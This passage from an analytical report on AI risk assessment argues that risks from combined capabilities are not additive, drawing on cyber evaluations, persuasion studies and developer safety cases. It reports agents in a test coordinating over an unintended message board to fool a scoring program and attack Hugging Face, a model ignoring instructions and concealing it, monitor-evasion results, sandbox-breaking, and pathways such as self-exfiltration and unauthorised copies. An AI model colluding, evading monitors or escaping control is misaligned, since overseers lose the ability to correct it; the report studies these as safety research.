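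The calculation assumes that a longer task is just more of the same work. If Zero Energy had contained a problem that Sol could not solve at all, Sol's horizon on other tasks would have been little help to an assessor. Horizons also do not measure autonomy alone, since tasks that take people longer often require more skill.

Comparing whole models cannot separate the two abilities, because GPT-6 Astra may differ from Sol in both. Models that are better at one also tend to be better at the other. Booz Allen scored 18 models separately on finding flaws and on how far they got through an attack, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.87. Most of that correlation comes from the models at the top and bottom of the ranking. Among the nine models ranked second to tenth, it is only 0.30. Kimi K3, for example, outscored Muse Spark 1.1 by 38 to 20 on finding flaws but trailed it by 38 to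 56 on the attack.

### Evidence from budgets and scaffolds

Changing how long a model can work, while keeping the model the same, comes closer to isolating the interaction. AISI's figures allow a partial version of the two-by-two comparison, using the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows on its single tasks as the short budget:

| | Stopped at 2.5 million tokens | Full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% |
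| GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably close to 0% | 100% |

AISI measured only the right-hand column. Sol's other cell must also be zero, because a run that never succeeded can't have succeeded earlier. For GPT-6.2 Astra, half the successful runs needed at least 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the short budget, so few if any can have finished within that budget.

The interaction is therefore close to 100 percentage points. A longer run did not help Sol, and switching to the new model would have added almost nothing in a short run, but the new model succeeded every time in a long run. A developer who introduced both changes and added up their separate effects would have predicted a risk near zero.

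This result assumes that Sol had a comparable budget, and a model told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked differently. It also shows an interaction between run length and everything new in the model, but doesn't separate the effects of each change. GPT-6.2 Astra may have used its long runs better because it had more cyber skill, because it was better at staying on task, or both.

Results on The Last Ones at different budgets are less extreme. The Decoder reports that in AISI's chart of steps completed against tokens used, older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest still improve rapidly past a million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models at budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The newer version of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but only after completing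 most of the steps. The three models in between were still improving at 100 million tokens. A larger budget seems to help most when a model has enough skill to use it and has not yet finished the task.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved more of AISI's single cyber tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens. The first two gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. Each model had the same token limit on these tasks, so the larger budgets cannot account for all the progress.

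Booz Allen tested 18 models without a scaffold (supporting software), and only Claude Mythos completed the attack without stolen login details. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, scoring 13 overall to Mythos's 80, and zero for finding flaws. But when Booz Allen put Claude Sonnet in an attack scaffold, it "rivaled" Mythos. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) identifies it as the 15th-ranked model and reports that it matched the leader.

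The model's training had not changed, so the scaffold must have supplied what was missing. That could be persistence, but Booz Allen's description of such software also includes tools, memory and feedback, and the experiment does not show which of them mattered. It also does not establish a positive interaction, since Mythos could already complete the attack alone and a scaffold had little room to improve its result. The finding still matters for a release decision, because anyone who judged Sonnet by its score without a scaffold would have badly underestimated it.

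### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. Their findings are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

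OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws they are given. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. While looking, they discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a service they all used.

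One agent set up the main message board on 8 July. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Most of the discussion was about cheating. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers, and they wanted to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, and they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers.

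Communication let the agents divide up the work. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

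That conclusion is only about the projects to deceive the scoring program. The investigation had no comparison group that could show whether a single agent could have broken into Hugging Face. A fair comparison would need similar agents with the same goal and no way to communicate. The agents that never found the board are a poor substitute, because many of them probably had tasks they could solve and no reason to cheat.

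The evidence about what happened is also incomplete. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" for much of the analysis. Their data missed a small part of the communication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

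Even so, the incident shows how an assessment can miss a combination. An assessor listing the agents' affordances would have written that they could not communicate, because OpenAI had designed the test that way. The combination that mattered included cyber skill, persistence, a large number of copies and a means of communication that nobody had intended to provide. It also included a propensity to act outside the assigned task, as some agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was not part of that task.

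About 700 agents took part in the attack, but in Booz Allen's simpler account, one model found new flaws, escaped its test environment and completed the whole attack. An assessor who accepted that account would probably conclude that testing a single agent is enough, which is risky given how many agents were involved. Booz Allen's own test gave each model one machine and no partners.

### Whether better cyber skill is enough to explain the results

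Someone could object that the change from Sol to the Astra models has little to do with autonomy and that the newer models are simply better at hacking. There is good evidence for this, because getting through Zero Energy required original security research and new techniques, and a model without the necessary skill would have failed however long it kept trying. Zorz reports that none of AISI's earlier ranges had produced such behaviour.

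Sol also seems to have had considerable endurance already. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved 7 of 11 long scenarios but only 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular later measured a "sharp increase" on FrontierCyber for GPT-6 Astra. Sol was also one of the models behind the agents in the July incident, which lasted several days, although the unreleased model may have done more of the sustained work.

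The evidence against the objection comes mostly from scaffolds. A scaffold greatly improved Claude Sonnet's result without changing what the model had learned in training. SANS, a security training organisation, argues that earlier models with a good scaffold and a few more attempts could already do what Mythos does. If that is right, differences in skill between models matter less than you would expect from their scores. But SANS was writing about Mythos, and nobody seems to have shown that a scaffold would get Sol through Zero Energy.

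Better technical skill probably explains most of the difference between Sol and the Astra models on Zero Energy. To check this, a person could give Sol the answer to each technical problem it cannot solve and leave it to do everything else. If Sol then finished, skill was its bottleneck, but if it still lost track of the task, endurance was at least part of the problem.

The additive claim is still wrong under this explanation, because the new skill led to a break-in only because the models could also keep working for 15 hours or more. If Sol already had that endurance, an assessor who tested it on Zero Energy would have found that the endurance added no risk, since Sol failed every time. The developer might then have recorded long unattended work as harmless and assessed only the cyber skill of the next model. The invented company made the same mistake with the abilities in the opposite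 order.

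## Persuasion combined with tool use

A model with nothing but a chat window can already change people's minds. Tools could add to the danger in several ways:

| Tool | Main effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts about a person | A more effective message | Mentioning the recipient's current project in an email |
| Remembering earlier conversations | A more effective message | Returning to a worry the person mentioned last month |
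| Sending messages | More people reached | Writing to strangers instead of waiting for them to open a chat |
| Running many conversations at once | More people reached | Talking to 10,000 people in the same hour |
| Acting on consent | A new kind of harm | Transferring money as soon as the person says yes |

The labels are approximate. For example, a model that remembers months of conversation could also build a friendship that a scammer could exploit, which is arguably a new harm, not just a better message. The tools also depend on one another, since running ten thousand copies of a model reaches nobody new if each copy has to wait for a user to open a chat.

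### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's agreement with the position by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group.

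The researchers varied the model, its instructions and its knowledge of the participant, so their separate effects are known:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size as the old one | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models only) | 2.32 |
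| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |

The personal data included people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and sometimes nine further details such as age and party. No method of using these data added more than one point to the persuasive effect. This is evidence against the common fear that a model needs only a few demographic facts to tailor an irresistible argument. However, an agent that can read someone's email would know far more about them, and that deeper knowledge might still help.

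The instruction to use facts changed how much information the models presented, not what they could look up, so it is only indirect evidence of how much a search tool would help. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Accuracy seemed to matter less. One model that was told to make things up made slightly more false claims, but its persuasiveness did not change significantly. A search tool would therefore probably make a model more persuasive mainly by giving it more information to present.

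The experiments also provide some evidence of a positive interaction, since the instruction to use facts helped the two most persuasive models more than it helped an older version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal data would shift opinion by 15.9 points, only 69 percent more than the average condition.

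A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

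The models' advantage seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching when the researchers limited them to human speed and length. A model that posts short comments may therefore lose much of the advantage it has in a long chat.

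### Phishing trials

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Personalised phishing combines persuasion with two of the tools (looking people up and sending messages). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes an early version from 2018, in which Seymour and Tully's software picked promising targets and sent them messages about topics from their social media. Between 30 and 66 percent of targets clicked, nearly three times the rate for traditional attacks.

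The best-known trial with a modern language model is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), which had 101 participants in four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12 percent of recipients to click. The rate was 54 percent for emails from human experts and also for emails from an AI system that researched its targets and wrote to them without help. It was 56 percent when a person assisted the AI. With about 25 people per group, each of the higher rates has a standard error of around 10 points, so the trial was too small to show whether the AI was slightly better or worse than the experts.

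The four groups nearly make a two-by-two comparison:

| | No research on the target | Research on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 12% | 54% |
| AI writer | Not tested | 54% |

If AI-written emails without research also got 12 percent, the interaction would be zero. It would be positive only if they did worse than ordinary phishing emails, which seems unlikely. Research therefore appears to account for most of the increase, whoever writes the email. However, the experts were probably better writers than whoever wrote the ordinary emails, so the top row reflects both research and writing skill. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot with 25 targets, does not supply the missing figure because both its AI-written and human-written texts were tailored to the recipient.

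The AI system was also faster than the people doing the same work by hand. An attacker could use the saved time to write to more people, so the trial is stronger evidence that the system helps attackers reach more people than that it makes each message more effective.

No later trial seems to have tested the missing group, and the newer evidence comes mostly from real attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to build lists of targets, register web domains, send phishing emails and check which ones had worked. The human operator mainly stepped in to refine the process. The group took mail records from at least eight organisations in one campaign. Attackers have combined these steps, but Anthropic gives no click rate and no comparison with a similar group working without AI.

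### Whether AI propaganda finds an audience

Influence campaigns are the main evidence against a large interaction between persuasion and tool use. AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce, and *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that campaigns using AI had become faster and larger. Most still struggle to get attention. In one mass-commenting campaign on Facebook and TikTok, OpenAI found that no comment had ten or more likes, replies or shares, and most had none.

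On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that did better, both summarised in Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew little attention. The same people used the same AI for the articles and the comments, so where the text appeared probably explains much of the difference in results.

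The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was the staff's own research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior.

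Investigators often rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far the content spreads. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that these were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact. The table sets them beside three campaigns from Anthropic's report:

| Campaign | How it tried to reach people | Category |
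|---|---|---|
| Commercial network run from France | About 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | A radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | 4 |
| Iranian operation | Articles in real publications; social media comments | 4 |
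| Russian operation in Latin America | A front organisation with real staff; fake leaks | 5 |

The campaigns with real outlets or real staff rank higher, though partly because the scale itself gives a higher category to content that moves from social media into the news. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, which DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) treats as an open question.

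The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and most got little response, so writing is clearly not the bottleneck. It is harder to tell whether the bottleneck is distribution or trust, because an established publication provides both. Some operators work on distribution, such as a group OpenAI describes that studied Facebook's groups, advertising and recommendation systems to reach more people, and kept backup accounts in case of bans. Others try to gain trust directly. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operation cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts in Iran.

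The most likely bottleneck is getting into channels that people already trust. So far this has taken human work, such as recruiting staff and dealing with editors, but AI may soon take over that work. The Iranian operators already used ChatGPT to prepare their pitches, and an agent with an email account could send a different pitch to every editor in a country.

These campaigns also relied mostly on articles and comments, which give the reader no chance to reply. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. A campaign that could hold conversations with large numbers of people might do better than these.

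### A small gain multiplied by a large one

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI model to contact 1,000 people a month, and 1 percent of them pay. A new model persuades 1.2 percent to pay. With messaging tools, either model could contact 50,000 people a month, or 3,000 if platforms block most of the accounts it uses.

| | 1,000 people | 50,000 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 victims | 500 | 30 |
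| New model | 12 victims | 600 | 36 |

Without the cap, the new model adds 2 victims and the tools add 490, so the additive claim predicts a total of 502. The true total is 600, so the interaction is 98. With the cap, the predicted total is 32 and the true total is 36, so the interaction falls to 4.

The additive claim can undercount the victims here by at most a sixth, however many people the tools reach, because the old model with the same tools would already find the other five sixths. If the only improvement were the one from personal data in the 2025 experiments, which added 0.43 points to a shift of about 9, the undercount would be at most about 5 percent. This is only a rough guide, because paying a fraudster is a different outcome from changing an opinion. The rise from 12 to 54 percent in the phishing trial would allow a much larger error, up to 78 percent of the clicks, but that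 rise is relative to ordinary phishing emails. If the fraudster already employs experts who research each target, the gain per message is zero and so is the interaction.

The developer could make a far worse mistake by testing the messaging tools only on harmless tasks, such as arranging meetings, and recording that they add no risk. It would then predict 12 victims when the correct figure is 600, or 36 with the cap. Almost all of this error comes from testing the tools without a persuasive model trying to use them for fraud.

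### Agents with access to email and payments

Personal agents give ordinary users several of these tools together. Such an agent can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Connecting those accounts changes the model's affordances.

Combining persuasion with tool use also changes which bottlenecks matter. A propagandist has to find an audience and win its trust, but a personal agent already has a user who trusts it enough to connect a bank card. Platforms cannot limit the agent's access to that user by closing fake accounts. Evidence from influence campaigns is therefore of little use for assessing an agent that persuades its own user, for instance to buy something unnecessary. It is more relevant when someone uses an agent to write to strangers.

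Access to payments also makes short-lived persuasion more useful. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in their 2026 study, a median of 10 months after most of the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Someone who has to make a payment the next day has time to reconsider, but if an agent pays as soon as its user agrees, the payment is made even if the user would have changed their mind by morning.

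No published assessment seems to test a persuasive model with memory, email and payments together. The 2026 study notes that most evaluations of AI persuasion, including its own, use text conversations. Its donation experiment comes close to testing payments, but the participants chose the amount themselves after the conversation. The 2024 phishing trial covers research and email, but it measured clicks rather than losses. Some developers may not assess persuasion at all. In early 2025, Raman and colleagues found that only some of the industry's safety frameworks considered it. A developer whose framework omits persuasion has no assessment of it to combine with an assessment of the new tools.

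A version of the donation experiment could fill part of the gap. Testers could run it with a less persuasive and a more persuasive model. In one condition, the model would make the payment as soon as the participant agrees. In the other, the participant would be left to make it a day later. If immediate payment increases donations more for the more persuasive model, persuasion and tool use interact. Testers could return the money afterwards to avoid real losses.

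### How the case compares with cyber

The evidence for non-additivity is weaker for persuasion than for cyber skill and autonomy. In AISI's tests on Zero Energy, the interaction between the new model and a long run was probably close to 100 percentage points. No persuasion study has measured all four cells for a model and its tools, and the closest trials suggest modest effects or leave out the cell that matters.

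There is also reason to expect a smaller interaction. An attack on a network has dozens of steps, so a small improvement at each one can make a large difference overall. A phishing email or a political comment has only one or two, so a slightly better message gets only slightly more clicks.

Long scams are an exception because the victim has to keep replying for weeks. If a scam takes 20 exchanges and the victim has a 90 percent chance of staying in the conversation each time, it succeeds 12 percent of the time. If that chance rises to 95 percent, it succeeds 36 percent of the time. A model without memory could hardly run such a scam alone, so persuasion and memory might interact strongly here.

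For single messages to strangers, adding the risks may be accurate enough if the developer has measured how many people the tools can reach and how well the old model would do with them. For long relationships, and for agents that can spend their users' money, the developer would need to test the combination.

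## When a new ability weakens the safeguards around an old one

A new model can raise one of its predecessor's risks by weakening the safeguard that kept that risk low. Suppose the invented company reviews each day's conversations overnight and closes the account of anyone using its model for a break-in. With the old model, a break-in took a skilled attacker several days, so the review nearly always happened before the attacker finished. With the new model, a break-in can take just ten hours. The review still detects attacks as well as before, but now often only after they are over.

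The company accepted the risk that attackers would use the old model for break-ins partly because of the overnight review, which worked only because attacks were slow. An assessor looking only for new pathways would write only that attackers could already use the old model this way and that the company had accepted the risk.

### Checking inherited assumptions

To find such cases, an assessor can treat the old safety case as a list of assumptions about the old model. For each assumption, the assessor names any new ability or affordance that could make it false, then retests whatever depends on it. If the company's new model is also better at recognising tests, the list might look like this:

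| Assumption in the old case | New ability that could break it | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A person steering the model would notice a harmful step | Working unattended | How often anyone notices harmful steps that testers plant in long runs |
| The overnight review comes before a break-in ends | Working unattended | Time from the first harmful step to an alert, against the time a break-in takes |
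| The model behaves in use as it does in tests | Recognising tests | Test results against monitored real use |
| The model refuses open requests for an attack | None | Refusals, because further training can change them |

The second assumption would be easy to overlook. The old case might say only that the company reviews all conversations, because nobody thought to mention how long an attack takes. For each safeguard, the assessor should ask which abilities the model must lack for the safeguard to work.

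Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist for finding defeaters, which are pieces of information that call part of a safety case into question. They wrote its 19 questions for arguments that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks, but several adapt well to a successor:

| Item on the checklist | Version for a successor |
|---|---|
| Circularity | Does the new test assume the old model's limits, for example by stopping after half an hour? |
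| Anchoring | Would the team have chosen this rating if it had not seen the predecessor's? |
| Interaction between safety cases | Does the case for one ability assume that a person watches every run, while the case for another assumes that nobody does? |
| Dependence on other systems | Could a customer's software supply what the old model lacked? |

In Barrett and colleagues' method, a defeater that survives investigation or remains unresolved leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. If the overnight review no longer comes in time, the new model might still be safe, but the old argument no longer supports that conclusion. The company has to repair the argument, perhaps by reviewing conversations every hour, rather than keep the old conclusion with slightly less confidence.

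The people who wrote the old case wanted it to succeed, so they are badly placed to challenge it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company also look for defeaters.

### An assumption that wore out

One assumption in Anthropic's reports on misalignment weakened over about six months. Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025. One of the report's main claims was that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. Such a model would probably make visible mistakes while carrying out a complicated hidden plan, so fairly simple monitoring could catch it.

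By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, but Anthropic argued that the model was too limited in long-term planning and hidden reasoning to cause ambitious harm while monitoring was in place.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, largely gave up this argument. With enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing, the model might be able to do everything that Anthropic's pathways to harm require. The only limits Anthropic still relied on were those on the model's ability to act covertly and to succeed reliably without practice. Monitoring mattered more than before because the model's general weakness no longer gave much protection.

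The 2025 and February reports each list the claims that hold up the argument, with examples of what would undermine them. Anthropic used the 2025 list to decide which later models the old case covered. It concluded that Opus 4.1 was covered but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were not. The April update does not go through the February list, but a reader can compare some of the claims with what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview:

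| Claim in February | What would undermine it | What Anthropic reported in April |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | One release brings a dramatic improvement | The gap from Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases |
| The alignment audit can find dangerous goals | A deliberately misaligned model gets past the whole audit and could still do harm | One such model got past the audit, but monitoring caught it |
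| The model has no new abilities that defeat outside safeguards | A dramatic improvement in covert harmful action | Some improvement, from a low level |
| People take part in critical safety research | The model does nearly all of it without expert review | People still reviewed important work |

The first claim clearly needed re-examining, and the second needed at least some work. In the audit exercise, Anthropic had trained a model to insert bugs into code only under particular conditions of use. Those conditions did not occur in the company's normal work, so such a model would have done no harm there, but Anthropic noted that a new tool or scaffold could change that.

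The larger capability gap also weakened the argument from experience. In February, Anthropic had reasoned that earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous hidden goals in wide use, so a similar model trained in a similar way probably had none either. It warned that this argument works only if the earlier model is not dramatically less capable. In April, Anthropic gave the argument less weight but did not drop it, because it judged that the parts of development most relevant to alignment still provided some continuity.

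### Fewer attempts but more success

The April update splits the risk into two questions: whether the model attempts a harmful act, and whether the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. A model can improve on the first and still be more dangerous overall, as these invented numbers show:

| | Attempts per task | Attempts that succeed | Successful harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
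| New model | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 1 in 200,000 |

The new model attempts harm half as often as the old one, but the risk of harm per task is five times as high. To keep that risk unchanged, attempts would have had to fall to 1 in 100,000 tasks. If the company also gives the new model ten times as many tasks, it should expect harm 50 times as often.

If the company measures both changes and adds them up, it gets 9.5 per million, above the true figure of 5. It is more likely to wrongly assume that the old safeguards work as well as before, count only the fall in attempts, and estimate 0.5 per million, a tenth of the true risk.

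Anthropic reached a similar, qualitative conclusion about Mythos Preview. It called the model the best aligned it had released, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The system card compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the experienced one for harder climbs. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview more ways to act than earlier models, often with less supervision.

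Anthropic observed that Mythos Preview, in rare cases, got around obstacles by ignoring instructions. In fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses, it was also dishonest about doing so or tried to make it harder to notice. At that rate, 100 million responses could still include up to 200 such cases. Anthropic found no evidence of a hidden goal behind them.

A model that waits for a good opportunity will attempt harm less often and succeed more often, so the two factors are not independent. Anthropic tested for this with SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task unnoticed while doing ordinary work. When told to try only if it was confident, Mythos Preview attempted one of the tasks and succeeded undetected about 35 percent of the time. On a second, similar test, the same instruction made its attempts less successful, so the first result may have been luck. Still, a fall in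 attempts is reassuring only if the model has become less willing to do harm rather than better at choosing when to try.

Monitoring can be useful even if it misses some attempts. Anthropic argues that a model willing to attempt harm once would probably do so again. If a monitor has an independent 70 percent chance of catching each attempt, it has a 91 percent chance of catching at least one of two, and the company can then look for the other. This helps little if the first successful attempt does irreversible damage.

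### Which safeguards weakened

To judge whether attempts would succeed, Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could reason without showing it, keep secrets and choose when to act. Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in 3.8 percent of SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, up from about zero for earlier models. It did about as well as Opus 4.6 on a second test of hidden side tasks, but was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret over a long conversation. A model that is more capable overall is therefore not necessarily better at everything that could defeat a safeguard, so assessors have to test these abilities separately.

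Anthropic acknowledges that none of these tests matches the harmful tasks it worries about. It also could not rule out that the model did badly on purpose, though it thought this unlikely.

The February and April reports both rate how much protection Anthropic gets from the model's lack of inclination to do harm, and how much from monitoring and related checks. For the six pathways in both reports, the ratings were:

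| Pathway | Lack of inclination, February → April | Monitoring and related checks, February → April |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, many times | Strong → moderate | Weak → weak |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Moderate → moderate | Moderate → moderate |
| Leaving hidden weaknesses in code | Moderate → moderate | Moderate → moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Strong → moderate | Moderate → weak |
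| Copying itself out of the company | Moderate → moderate | Moderate → weak |
| Running an unauthorised copy inside the company | Moderate → weak | Weak → weak |

Five of the twelve ratings fell and none rose. Three of those five concern inclination, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview better aligned than Opus 4.6. One reason is that the model's habit of working around obstacles could conceivably lead it to start an unauthorised copy just to finish a task. Another is that Anthropic trusted its evidence less, because a more capable model is better able to hide something from an audit.

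The labels are broad, and Anthropic may have applied them more strictly the second time. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the additive claim, under which all twelve ratings would have stayed the same.

### A change in the model or in what people know

Anthropic's overall rating for this kind of risk went up once more during 2026:

| Date | Models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
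| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August | All models as of mid-July | Low |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's argument in August supported a rating of very low risk, but the company chose a higher rating, "only low due to increased uncertainty". The higher rating therefore reflected uncertainty about the estimate more than a higher estimate.

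The August argument extends the split between attempts and success. It divides misalignment into the kinds Anthropic already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is its probability, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. One supporting claim is that the models lack strong covert abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is wrong, many of the others fail too, much as Barrett and colleagues' method would predict.

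In the weeks around the August report, Anthropic also faced questions about security incidents. In a letter on behalf of a member of the US Congress, Casar's office (2026) referred to three incidents and a review of 141,006 runs, and asked which models and evaluations the review covered. Mowshowitz describes the incidents as the hacking of real websites and says Anthropic noticed them only in a review prompted by the July events at OpenAI. The reason quoted from the report for the higher rating is more general than these incidents, and it is not clear how much they contributed.

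The August report also covered a new Anthropic model, Model 2, which was for internal use only and somewhat more capable than the released Mythos 5. The label's move from "very low" to "low" alone doesn't show how much of the change came from new models and how much from new doubts about old ones.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded its February safety verdict as a result. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "retroactive downgrade". Anthropic changed the verdict because it had wrongly assumed that the filters were working for all conversations, not because any model had become more dangerous.

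Something similar happened with the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. In February, Anthropic stated that it did not train models in ways that directly encouraged this reasoning to look a particular way, which is one reason to trust the reasoning as evidence. In April, it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the system that assigns rewards in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error had also affected the training of Opus 4.6, the model described in the February case, so an assumption in that case was already wrong.

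The two kinds of change require different corrections. Suppose a company will accept a risk of up to 2.5 in a million. It estimated its old model's risk at 1 in a million and finds that the new model adds another 1, for a total of 2. If it then learns that a safeguard was broken all along and the old model's risk was 3, the new model's total is 4, assuming the increment is still 1. Both models are over the limit, so the company has to reconsider the old release as well as the new one. If instead the new model is better at getting past a working safeguard, the old estimate is still correct and only the increment is wrong.

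A comparison with the predecessor can hide the first problem completely. If the new model's risk were also 3, the company could truthfully report that the new model was no riskier than one it had already accepted. A developer should publish two estimates, one for the new model and one for the predecessor based on current knowledge.

### Whether the safeguards keep up

A developer could reply, with good evidence, that safeguards improve too, so an old risk may fall when a new model arrives. While Mythos Preview was in use inside Anthropic, the company replaced a monitor that judged transcripts immediately with one that reasons about them first. Anthropic tested both on 69 runs in which Mythos Preview had completed a hidden side task. The older monitor flagged 70 percent of them and the newer one flagged 93 percent.

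If that improvement cut the new model's successful attempts by the same proportion, the risk in the invented example would drop from 5 per million to about 1.2, close to the old model's 1. The real effect is less certain, because neither monitor caught the strongest attack that a METR tester devised, and the newer monitor did slightly worse on a few of the other tests.

A new ability can also strengthen a safeguard directly. Mythos Preview's cyber skill made it better at getting around restrictions, but Anthropic also used that skill to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it trains and tests models. Restricting access also helped. The February report had considered sabotage at other AI developers and in governments, but the April update left out risks from outside use because only a small set of customers had access.

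Even with these improvements, Anthropic concluded in April that the overall risk had risen. It also said that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably be even riskier, and that keeping risk low would require faster progress on safeguards. A developer who relies on better safeguards should test them against the new model, because a monitor that catches 93 percent of one model's attempts may catch a smaller share of the next model's.

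Evidence from such tests is becoming harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence when a model picks up signs that it is being tested. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic addressed this partly through monitored use inside the company. It also suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested and reran the tests. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but deception and attempts to gain power changed little.

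Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from the November assessment of Mythos 5.2. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used outside files or login details in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. If attempts at serious harm fell by the same proportion, their success rate could rise twelvefold without increasing the risk. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, so some of the fall may reflect better behaviour only in tests.

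## Deciding whether the comparison can stand

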